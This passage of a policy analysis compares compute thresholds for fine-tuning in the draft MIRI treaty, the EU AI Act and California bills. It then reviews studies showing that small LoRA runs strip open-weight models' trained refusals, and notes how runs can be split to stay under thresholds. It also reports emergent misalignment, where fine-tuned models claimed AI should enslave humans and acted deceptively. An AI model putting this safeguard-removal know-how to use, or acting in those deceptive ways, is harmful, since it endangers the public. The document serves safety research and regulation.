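The LoRA run in the worked example, on an 8-billion-parameter model, took about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Whether a rule applies to a run of that size depends on the type of threshold it uses. An absolute threshold is a fixed number of FLOP for the run itself. A relative threshold is a share of the compute used to train the base model. A cumulative threshold is also a fixed number of FLOP, but it applies to the total compute for the base model's training and all later training.

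### Fixed limits on a single run

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets three absolute compute thresholds in *Article IV*, its article on training, which is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they begin, and anyone may carry out a smaller run without oversight. Both the ban and the reporting duty cover post-training between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, but the ban presumably prevails. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) repeats the three figures in its *Summary* (2026).

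A LoRA run on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so it reaches the reporting threshold at about 36 billion tokens and the ban at about 360 billion. Full fine-tuning reaches them at 24 billion and 240 billion. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in programming and mathematics on question-and-answer sets of only about 100 million tokens each, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning is far below either limit. An adapter run would need a report only if it resembled continued pretraining or involved a lot of reinforcement learning, where the compute used to sample answers probably counts too.

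The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted the lowest threshold to be high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. It estimates that a 10²⁴ run costs around a million dollars, so a 10²² run would cost roughly $10,000. Reporting is a serious burden by comparison, because the report must include all the training code and the state must give inspectors supervised access to the data. The inspectors then have 30 days to respond, can extend that deadline, and may order a pause once the run is under way.

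Under the treaty, the base model's compute doesn't count towards the limit on a later run. People may keep using models from before the treaty, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and may post-train them with up to 10²³ FLOP. For DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that limit is 2.5% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be 0.1%. A fixed limit is proportionally stricter for stronger base models, which seems right for a treaty meant to stop the frontier from advancing.

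California's vetoed SB 1047 set a much higher absolute limit. Fine-tuning would have created a new covered model only if the base model was already covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A base model was generally covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. A LoRA run on a 400-billion-parameter base model would reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after about 19 trillion tokens, more than many developers use for pretraining.

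Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the bill apparently didn't count fine-tuning at all if the base model was under 10²⁶. A company could have started with a model at 9 × 10²⁵, added 5 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning and stayed outside the bill, although the total of 1.4 × 10²⁶ was over the threshold.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the provider of a model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's indicative test, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For the most advanced models, it also expects a change in risk that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen.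 It gives no calculation to justify the one-third figure, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it.

The Commission first considered an absolute compute limit. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the consultation draft would have treated anyone who used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to modify a model as the provider of the modified model. A LoRA run would have reached that limit after 94 billion tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model, but after only 11 billion on a 70-billion-parameter model, because each token takes more arithmetic in a larger model. The Commission says it chose a relative limit for this reason, so that the same amount of additional data is treated the same way regardless of the model's size.

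It doesn't treat all training methods alike, however. If the original model has $P$ parameters and its developer trained it on $D_0$ tokens, the original compute was about $6PD_0$. A LoRA run on $D_1$ tokens takes about $4PD_1$, so it exceeds a third of the original when

$$4PD_1 > \tfrac{1}{3}\,(6PD_0), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad D_1 > \tfrac{1}{2}D_0$$

With full fine-tuning, the factor of 6 appears on both sides and cancels, so the limit is a third of the original tokens. LoRA therefore lets a company use 50% more data than full fine-tuning before it becomes a provider. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is 7.5 trillion tokens with LoRA and 5 trillion with full fine-tuning. The difference shrinks at higher ranks, and at rank 256 on matrices 4,096 wide, the LoRA limit is about 42% of the original tokens.

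Only a developer who merged a long series of adapters could make much use of this discount. By the earlier estimate of adapter capacity, a rank-256 adapter on a model of this size can hold perhaps 1.4 billion tokens' worth of text, so a single adapter would be full long before it had been trained on trillions. An ordinary adapter run is far below either limit. The run in the worked example, at 9.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, is about 250,000 times too small.

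If a company could count only the operations on the adapter's own parameters, the limit for a rank-16 adapter would be about 900 trillion tokens, or 60 times the original dataset. This is another reason to reject the narrow reading of "directly contributing".

A modifier who can't be expected to know the original compute, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed limit instead. For most general-purpose models, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, because the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose above 10²³. For models with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵, the point at which the AI Act presumes such risk. These are roughly the lowest limits that the one-third rule could produce for each kind of model, so modifiers face a stricter limit when a developer keeps its training compute secret and they can't estimate it. For the 8-billion-parameter example, the LoRA limit falls from 7.5 trillion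 tokens to about 1 trillion.

A modifier who crosses the limit becomes a provider but, for a model without systemic risk, has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, including risk assessment.

The original provider can't trigger the one-third rule, however much more training it does. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the draft had left open whether a developer's own modifications could create a new model. In the final version, all of those modifications are part of the same model's lifecycle.

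The July 2025 text of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still appears to be current. The official page gives the date as 18 July 2025, and the Commission was still offering the original files there in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for the guidelines, but this looks like a mistake. Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

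The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says the Commission can enforce those duties with fines from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The compute threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

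### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding fine-tuning compute to the total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. This relative limit is lower than the Commission's, and unlike the Commission, they derive it. They wrote with Executive Order 14110 in mind, a since-revoked US order that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but didn't explain how to treat fine-tuning.

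Their aim is to find the smallest increase in compute that measurably improves a model. They use data from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) introduced a model called Chinchilla and measured how loss falls as compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the loss has a standard deviation of about 1%, so a fall of about 2% is needed for 95% confidence that the model has improved. They then assume that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15:

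$$\left(\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}}\right)^{-0.15} = 0.98, \qquad \frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}} = 0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed fall in loss and the exponent. A 1% fall in loss would need only 7% more compute. With an exponent of −0.10 instead of −0.15, the 2% fall would need 22% more.

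The exponent also seems to be applied to the wrong quantity. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, part of the loss is fixed, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and only the rest shrinks at roughly this rate. For Chinchilla, the fixed part is about 1.69 out of a total near 1.94, so 14.4% more compute lowers the total loss by only about 0.3%, too little to distinguish from noise. A 2% fall takes about three times the compute. With this correction, the argument would exempt almost all fine-tuning, which is a stronger reason to reject average loss as the test than to reject 15% as the limit.

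Average loss is a poor test for fine-tuning because it covers every kind of text. Suppose one test token in a thousand concerns a certain branch of chemistry, and fine-tuning halves the model's loss on those tokens. If they were about as hard to predict as the rest, the average falls by only 0.05%, which is too little to show how much better the model has become at that chemistry. The scaling law also describes models trained from scratch on broad data, while a fine-tuner chooses data for one purpose.

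In the same paper, Pistillo and Villalobos plot test scores for three families of fine-tuned models (Bloomz, Flan and Minerva) against those of their base models, to show that fine-tuning can have a large effect, especially on narrow tasks. In every case the fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute, so it would not have counted under their own rule. They also quote a report that a change in training objective drastically improved performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the pretraining compute. They regard such cases as exceptions.

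The 15% limit is easier to defend as a way to find companies that are really retraining a model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it corresponds to more than $15 million of fine-tuning, which few organisations could afford. But it creates a sharp cutoff. If the base model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tuning with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is just under 15% and doesn't count, although the two together exceed 10²⁶. With slightly more fine-tuning, all of the fine-tuning compute would count towards the total.

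The limits can be compared by how many tokens a low-rank LoRA run needs to reach them. Both base models were trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Threshold | LoRA tokens, 8 billion parameters | LoRA tokens, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, reporting (10²² FLOP) | 310 billion | 36 billion |
| Draft treaty, post-training ban (10²³ FLOP) | 3.1 trillion | 360 billion |
| European Commission, one third | 7.5 trillion | 7.5 trillion |
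| European Commission, original compute unknown | 1.0 trillion | 120 billion |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% | 3.4 trillion | 3.4 trillion |

### A small adapter on a large model

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both use cumulative compute thresholds. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. Both rules are simple to apply when a developer trains and fine-tunes its own model, because each adapter run adds to the total. The developer has to monitor when that total crosses the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, this monitoring continues throughout the model's life, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows the model has met or will meet the threshold.

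Suppose a hospital uses 10¹⁸ FLOP to train an adapter on another developer's model, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The combined total is still about 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. If that total alone determined who had duties, the hospital would have to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents after running one chip for an hour. Everyone else who trained an adapter on the model would have the same duties.

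The Commission avoids this by first asking whether the hospital is a provider. The hospital's fine-tuning run used far less than a third of the original model's training compute, so the hospital is not a provider. SB 53 appears to reach the same result through its definition of a frontier developer, which depends on the computing power that the person used or intends to use. Rules based on compute thresholds need two tests, one for whether the model is large enough to matter and one for whether the person did enough of the training.

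Because there are two separate tests, a modified model can exceed the EU compute threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. For example, a second company might add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a base model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training, so the second company doesn't become a provider under the indicative test. The first company doesn't have to count compute that another company used on its own account. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant or designate the model on its own initiative.

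### Adding up successive runs

A developer can also stay below a threshold by dividing a run. *Article IV* of the draft treaty applies its limits to each run and has no rule for adding runs together. A developer could train eleven adapters in separate runs of 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, merging each into the model before starting the next. Each run would be too small to report, but together they would use just over 10²³ FLOP, the limit for post-training.

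If one laboratory had planned all eleven runs, inspectors could reasonably treat them as a single training run, because the examples in *Article II* include curriculum training, in which a developer trains a model in planned stages. That would be much harder to justify if eleven strangers had each downloaded the previous person's model and trained it a little further.

The same problem affects the one-third rule, which is based on the compute used for "the modification" but doesn't specify how to count several modifications. Suppose five companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the compute behind the version it received. The last version would have about 3.7 times the original model's compute behind it, but none of the five would have become a provider. Even if each company's compute were measured against the original model's, the five could still add a total of 150%.

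Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning that passes 15% "in one instance or in the aggregate", which covers a developer who splits its own run. They don't specify whether the aggregate includes work by other people. If it does, the last person in a long chain could pass the threshold with a trivial adapter. Otherwise, companies could divide the work among themselves to stay under the threshold.

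It also matters whether the runs build on each other. When a trainer merges one adapter and then trains another on top, the final model benefits from both runs, so the rule should add their compute. But a company might train separate adapters for a million customers, with each customer's model benefiting from only one run. At 9.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each, those runs would total almost 10²⁴, a tenth of the European threshold, without making any single model more capable. The Commission's general principle is to count compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which supports adding only the runs that led to a given version. However, the Commission also treats all of a provider's later work as part of one model, so a regulator could argue for the larger total.

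Adding up the compute of every training run that led to the modified model is the better rule in principle. But it requires every trainer to record the compute of each run and pass the figure on, and someone who merges an adapter from an anonymous source may have no way to find out how much compute its training used.

### Why small runs are exempt

Ordinary adapter runs fall far below all of these thresholds by design, partly because there are so many of them. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, listed more than a million at the end of 2024, and Pistillo and Villalobos report that over 80,000 of them were fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama alone. By comparison, The Stack reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the Commission's 10²³ threshold, with another 126 that might exceed it. A regulator can correspond with the developers of a few hundred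 models but can't review 80,000 adapted copies, and most of the reports would describe changes of no public interest.

Another reason is the burden on researchers. For a university group whose run lasts 40 minutes on one chip, filling in a report would take longer than the training, and a 30-day wait for approval would make ordinary research impractical. Researchers usually train many adapters to compare settings, as in the LoRA experiments, so requiring approval for each one would be hardest on those with the least money.

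Counting every small run could also discourage useful training. Pistillo and Villalobos object that a fully cumulative count would include the fine-tuning developers do to align models with human preferences. A developer just below a threshold would have a reason to do less of it. The effect is probably small because this training uses so little compute, but a regulator would gain almost nothing from counting it.

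These reasons are good if a small run makes only a small change to the model. That is a fair assumption about general abilities but a bad one about trained refusals, which can be removed by a run that uses thousands of times less compute than the lowest threshold in the table.

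## Removing safeguards with small fine-tuning runs

Most of an open-weight model's safeguards are trained refusals, and someone who has downloaded the weights can remove nearly all of these refusals with a LoRA run on about a hundred examples. Even at a million tokens, counting repeated passes, the run would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on an 8-billion-parameter model, or less than two minutes on one H100. The lowest threshold in the draft treaty is roughly 300,000 times that much compute.

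### Why refusal is easy to undo

Safety training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves most of its pretraining knowledge in place, including anything it learned about dangerous subjects. A fine-tuning run that removes refusals therefore only has to change how the model responds to requests it could already answer, without teaching it chemistry or hacking.

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the network's internal computation. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) cites several studies that trace refusal to one or a few directions (particular patterns in the vectors that pass between layers) and to a low-rank part of the weights. LoRA is well suited to removing refusal for this reason. A rank-1 adapter can change a layer's output only along one direction, but that may be enough if refusal depends on one direction.

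Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied what remains inside a model after such an attack. They first trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the original model's activations. They did this for six open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on harmful examples. The unchanged classifier still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time in the damaged models, compared with 50% for guessing.

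That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that only counted the words in each prompt reached about 84%. Models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions. The ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart seems to come from pretraining, and the attack left most of it intact.

Lee and colleagues then ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text and copied the original's internal state into the damaged model at one layer. Copying at a shallow layer did little, but copying past a certain depth, about halfway up in Llama-3.1-8B, restored refusals. The layers above still had their altered weights, so they could still produce a refusal if they received the right input.

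### From Llama 2 to later open-weight models

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They used LoRA on compressed weights, as QLoRA does, with one GPU and a budget of less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the adapted model refused five. The adapted model's scores on two tests of general ability rose by about one point each, so the training hadn't made it noticeably less capable.

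Lermen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a simple trick in the prompt. With the trick, the original models still refused 35% to 55% of another set of harmful instructions, while the adapted 7B and 70B models refused none. Fine-tuning also made refusals rare for requests about copyright, which the training data didn't cover. These figures measure how often the models refused, and a model that answers can still give wrong or useless instructions. Lermen and colleagues thought the scope for misuse of the models of the time was limited.

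In the same year, Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that an attacker could remove safeguards without access to the weights. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and a tiny dataset. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals.

Developers have put more work into safety training since Llama 2. The largest recent replication, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, most of them fine-tuning. A judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 sets of training settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general knowledge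 test fell by no more than a tenth.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. In preliminary tests of harmful LoRA training on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. A model in that state may comply with any request, but its answers are much less useful to a criminal.

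Some of the 21 models, however, refused few harmful requests even before fine-tuning. The set includes models that had only been pretrained, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering. The six models that Lee and colleagues used are a cleaner test, because all of them refused more than 90% of harmful requests at the start. After training on a hundred harmful examples, none refused more than 6%. Across both studies, the newest models are from the Qwen3 family, released in 2025, and the largest model has 70 billion parameters. Applying the result to bigger or newer models is an extrapolation, though nothing in these tests suggests that larger models keep their safeguards better.

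### When the training data is harmless

A hospital or school that fine-tunes a model may accidentally remove the model's refusals. How often this happens is much less certain than whether a determined attacker can remove them deliberately.

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues trained four models on ordinary conversations, using LoRA, two soft-prompt methods and IA³, which learns to scale some of the numbers inside each block. Across 235 usable versions, the share of safe responses fell by 2.6 percentage points on average, too little to distinguish from chance. Results varied widely, however. LoRA and IA³ tended to keep or slightly improve safety, while soft prompts tended to lower it, and Gemma-7B was the only base model with a significant decline.

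Other results depend on how researchers measure safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics. After the mathematics training, the share of test prompts that drew harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for Qwen-3-4B. The Llama model scored as safer than the original on one set of safety questions and less safe on another.

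Some of the worst apparent safety losses were scoring errors. A Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions began answering harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of those replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking that a model still writes coherent text before trusting its safety score.

Hossain and colleagues report a worse result for harmless data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on their harmfulness scale after training on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious training. In both cases, they selected the most harmful outcome of their 40 attempts. That is a reasonable way to test against an attacker, but it overstates what will happen when a hospital trains one adapter with sensible settings. The hospital still can't tell from its training data alone whether the model will refuse harmful requests as it did before,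 so it has to test the finished model.

### Whether LoRA does more damage than full fine-tuning

In LLaVA, a model that works with images and text, LoRA weakened refusals more than full fine-tuning did, even though LoRA changes fewer numbers and often forgets less of what the model knew. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) reports that, after training on the same data, the 7-billion-parameter version failed to refuse 10.6% of harmful instructions with LoRA and 6.5% with full fine-tuning. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 4.4% and 2.1%.

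The training data contained some harmful conversations. After Zong and colleagues removed the ones they could find, the difference largely disappeared (6.0% against 5.8% for the smaller model, and 1.0% against 1.7% for the larger). They suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including harmful ones. Training settings could also partly explain the difference, since LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate.

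For deliberate attacks, the comparison by Hossain and colleagues is more reliable because they searched for the best settings for each method. Harmful training averaged 0.81 across their models with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues also found no practical difference on Llama-3.1-8B, where both methods reduced refusals to zero. An attacker can therefore use LoRA, which needs less compute, and get about the same result. With harmless data, the evidence doesn't yet show which method is safer.

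### Emergent misalignment

Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can cause harmful behavior that the user didn't ask for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o gave such answers to about 20% of a selected set of open questions and otherwise answered normally.

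When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write it without the wider change in behavior, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain that change. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users, and that it carried this behavior over to other subjects.

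These models also behaved differently from models trained to accept harmful requests. The harm appears in answers to innocent questions, so a safety test that only counts refusals could miss it.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used other narrow sets of harmful training data to produce the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, and in models as small as half a billion parameters. The effect also appeared under full fine-tuning, so it isn't specific to LoRA. This gives regulators another reason not to exempt adapters by rank or parameter count, because a rank-1 change to one matrix can alter how a model behaves across many subjects.

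### Defences that need a willing trainer

Safe LoRA is a repair that a trainer applies after fine-tuning. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two public versions of the same model, one fresh from pretraining and one after safety training. For each weight matrix, they subtract the first from the second to get $V$, which records everything post-training did to that matrix. If $\Delta W$ is the adapter's product, the method can replace it with

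$$\Delta W' = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}\,\Delta W$$

where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in $V$. The multiplication favours the parts of the update that lie along directions in which post-training changed the matrix most, and weakens the others. The method does this only in layers where the original and projected updates differ by more than a set amount. That was about 11% of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

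The procedure needs no extra data or training. After fine-tuning on purely harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat with Safe LoRA scored 1.06 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). The theory behind it is less solid, because $V$ mixes safety training with everything else the model learned in post-training, such as following instructions. The formula also changes both the size and direction of the update, so some of the benefit could come from a weaker adapter.

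Vishnubhotla and colleagues later compared Safe LoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models and four harmless tasks, for a total of 16 comparisons. Among the most accurate versions from each method, Safe LoRA was safer in 11 comparisons and less safe in five. The safest Safe LoRA versions gave fewer harmful answers than the most accurate ordinary LoRA versions in 15 comparisons, but this favors Safe LoRA because only its versions were chosen for safety.

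The effect on accuracy varied just as widely. On school mathematics, the safest version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 50%, compared with 68% for ordinary LoRA, although a slightly less safe version kept nearly all of the accuracy. Qwen-3-4B became more accurate and safer on the same task, while Qwen-3-8B became less accurate and less safe when trained on science questions.

Several later methods act during training instead. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports rates of harmful responses close to the original model's after fine-tuning on harmless data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 72% to 79% of the time after ordinary LoRA training on harmful data, and that its own method kept the rate low but lost some performance on useful tasks. Both papers test their own methods, so these results need independent checks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman add that methods which restrict the update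 often fail when teaching a model long reasoning, because that takes more training and larger changes to the weights.

Lee and colleagues tested a defence against an attacker who knows what the defender has done, a test that new defences often lack. The defence, based on a method from 2025, freezes the layers where refusal seems to be located. They froze every layer up to the depth at which refusals had come back in their earlier experiment, which was the first 18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the attack on the remaining layers.

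With a hundred harmful examples, refusals stayed at 3% or less in all six models. The damage had moved to the layers above the frozen ones. A second judge still found fewer unsafe answers than without the defence, partly because more answers came with legal or ethical warnings.

Freezing worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. When 5% of the examples in an otherwise useful training set were harmful, the frozen model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing is therefore useful when a customer's data contains a few harmful examples by mistake, but it does little to stop a customer who can deliberately add more.

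Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that deletes the two strongest directions of the update. It restored refusals in four models after short attacks, but on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and an attacker who knew about it defeated it.

All of these methods need the cooperation of whoever controls the training run. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can apply them whether or not the customer agrees, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out.

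### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training builds the defence into the weights before release, so that it might hold even if the person fine-tuning the model won't cooperate. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the model so that its refusals survive them. Other methods disrupt the internal patterns behind harmful answers or train the model to withstand disturbances to its internal values. Developers of open-weight models have a strong interest in such defences because they can't supervise what people do with downloaded copies.

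Defences against this kind of fine-tuning mostly haven't worked so far. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while tests by other researchers support only several hundred. In their own tests, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by TAR's developers had a worst harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its score on the general knowledge test had fallen from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it came from wrong answers.

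They also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made no difference on the other two models. Four of the defences left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others lowered the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test to between 7% and 9%, and those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after attack.

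The researchers used the inventors' default settings, which may have understated how well the defences can work, and several of the methods were meant for weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two defences against a short attack in which only 2% of the data was harmful. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, every tuned version still scored 0.82 or higher.

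These defences can therefore make accidental damage less likely, and perhaps delay a careless attacker, but a developer shouldn't count on them when deciding whether to release weights. The tests covered only defences that try to preserve refusals. They didn't cover filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which aims to prevent the model from learning that material at all.

### Restoring refusals with LoRA

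The properties that make refusal easy to remove also let developers restore it with little compute. Xue and Mirzasoleiman studied three open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had been trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. This kind of training often weakens a model's refusals. Developers can restore them with more safety training, but using full fine-tuning for it tends to make the model worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax.

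With LoRA, even at rank 1, the models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and kept most of their performance in mathematics, science and programming, with a slight drop in a few cases. Full fine-tuning on the same refusals changed most weight matrices in many more directions, with an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that most of those changes did nothing for safety and interfered with reasoning. LoRA's advantage disappeared on an ordinary instruction-following model, so it may be specific to reasoning models.

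*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) is more optimistic, describing LoRA as a safety patch that improved several kinds of model with negligible loss of general performance. Zong and colleagues also restored refusals in models that work with images by training them on only about 3,000 questions and answers.

A user who doesn't want a safety adapter can choose not to load it or, if the developer has merged it into the model, train the refusals away again. The adapter is most useful to people who want a safe model but have damaged one by accident.

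Their repair runs use the same method as an attack and roughly as little compute. A FLOP threshold low enough to cover runs that remove refusals would therefore also cover runs that restore them, along with nearly every other adapter anyone trains. The two kinds of run differ in whether the examples teach the model to comply or to refuse.

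## Adding dangerous capabilities with small fine-tuning runs

Removing a model's refusals gives the user access to what the model could already do. A small fine-tuning run might also make the model better at something dangerous, such as biological weapons work or breaking into computers, which would be a more serious gap in rules that exempt small runs. Whether a small run can do this depends mostly on how much of the ability the base model already has.

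### Unlocking, eliciting and teaching

Suppose a model gives no useful answer to a question about viruses, but answers it correctly after fine-tuning. It may have been able to answer before but refused, so the training unlocked the answer. It may have had the skill but seldom used it, perhaps because it answered too quickly or misread the question's format, so the training elicited the skill. Or it may never have learned the answer, so the training taught it.

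A higher score after training fits all three explanations, so researchers need other evidence to distinguish them. To check for unlocking, they can compare the model's accuracy before and after training on questions it never refused. If that accuracy stays the same, the training probably changed only how often the model refuses. The Llama 2 adapter that removed nearly all refusals fits this pattern, since the model's general ability hardly changed.

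To check for eliciting, researchers try to bring out the skill without supplying any knowledge of the subject. They can sample the original model a hundred times on each problem and see whether a right answer ever turns up, put solved examples in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on unrelated text. If one of these works, the ability was probably there already. (Repeated sampling proves little on multiple-choice questions, where guesses are often right.)

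Teaching is the hardest to demonstrate because the test requires a model that lacks the knowledge. The best evidence comes from a model pretrained without data on the subject. Such a model should fail the checks for eliciting and improve only when its new training data covers the subject. It may still have picked up some knowledge in pretraining, though. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in a collection of English documents.

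### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare different kinds of improvement by asking how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute $C$.
2. Apply the improvement and measure the score again.
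3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

If the fine-tuning run used $F$ FLOP, then each fine-tuning FLOP replaced $(C' - C)/F$ FLOP of extra pretraining. This ratio measures how disproportionate the improvement was to the compute used for fine-tuning, which the gain alone doesn't show.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, is a good example. Its pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and its developers then used about 10¹⁹ FLOP to fine-tune it to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it outperformed GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the disproportion was at least

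$$\frac{3.1 \times 10^{23} - 1.5 \times 10^{22}}{10^{19}} \approx 30{,}000$$

Much of this gain came from the tools, since a calculator does arithmetic better than any amount of pretraining. On translation, Toolformer hardly improved at all, although it had a translation tool. The same calculation for other cases that Davidson and colleagues describe gives very different results:

| Fine-tuning | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of pretraining compute | Disproportion |
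|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, arithmetic, dates | Over 20 | 0.07% | About 30,000 or more |
| Toolformer | Translation | About 1 | 0.07% | About 0 |
| Programming puzzles the model wrote itself | Programming | About 22 or more | 0.04% | About 50,000 or more |
| Minerva | Harder mathematics and science | Over 67 | 10% | Over 650 |
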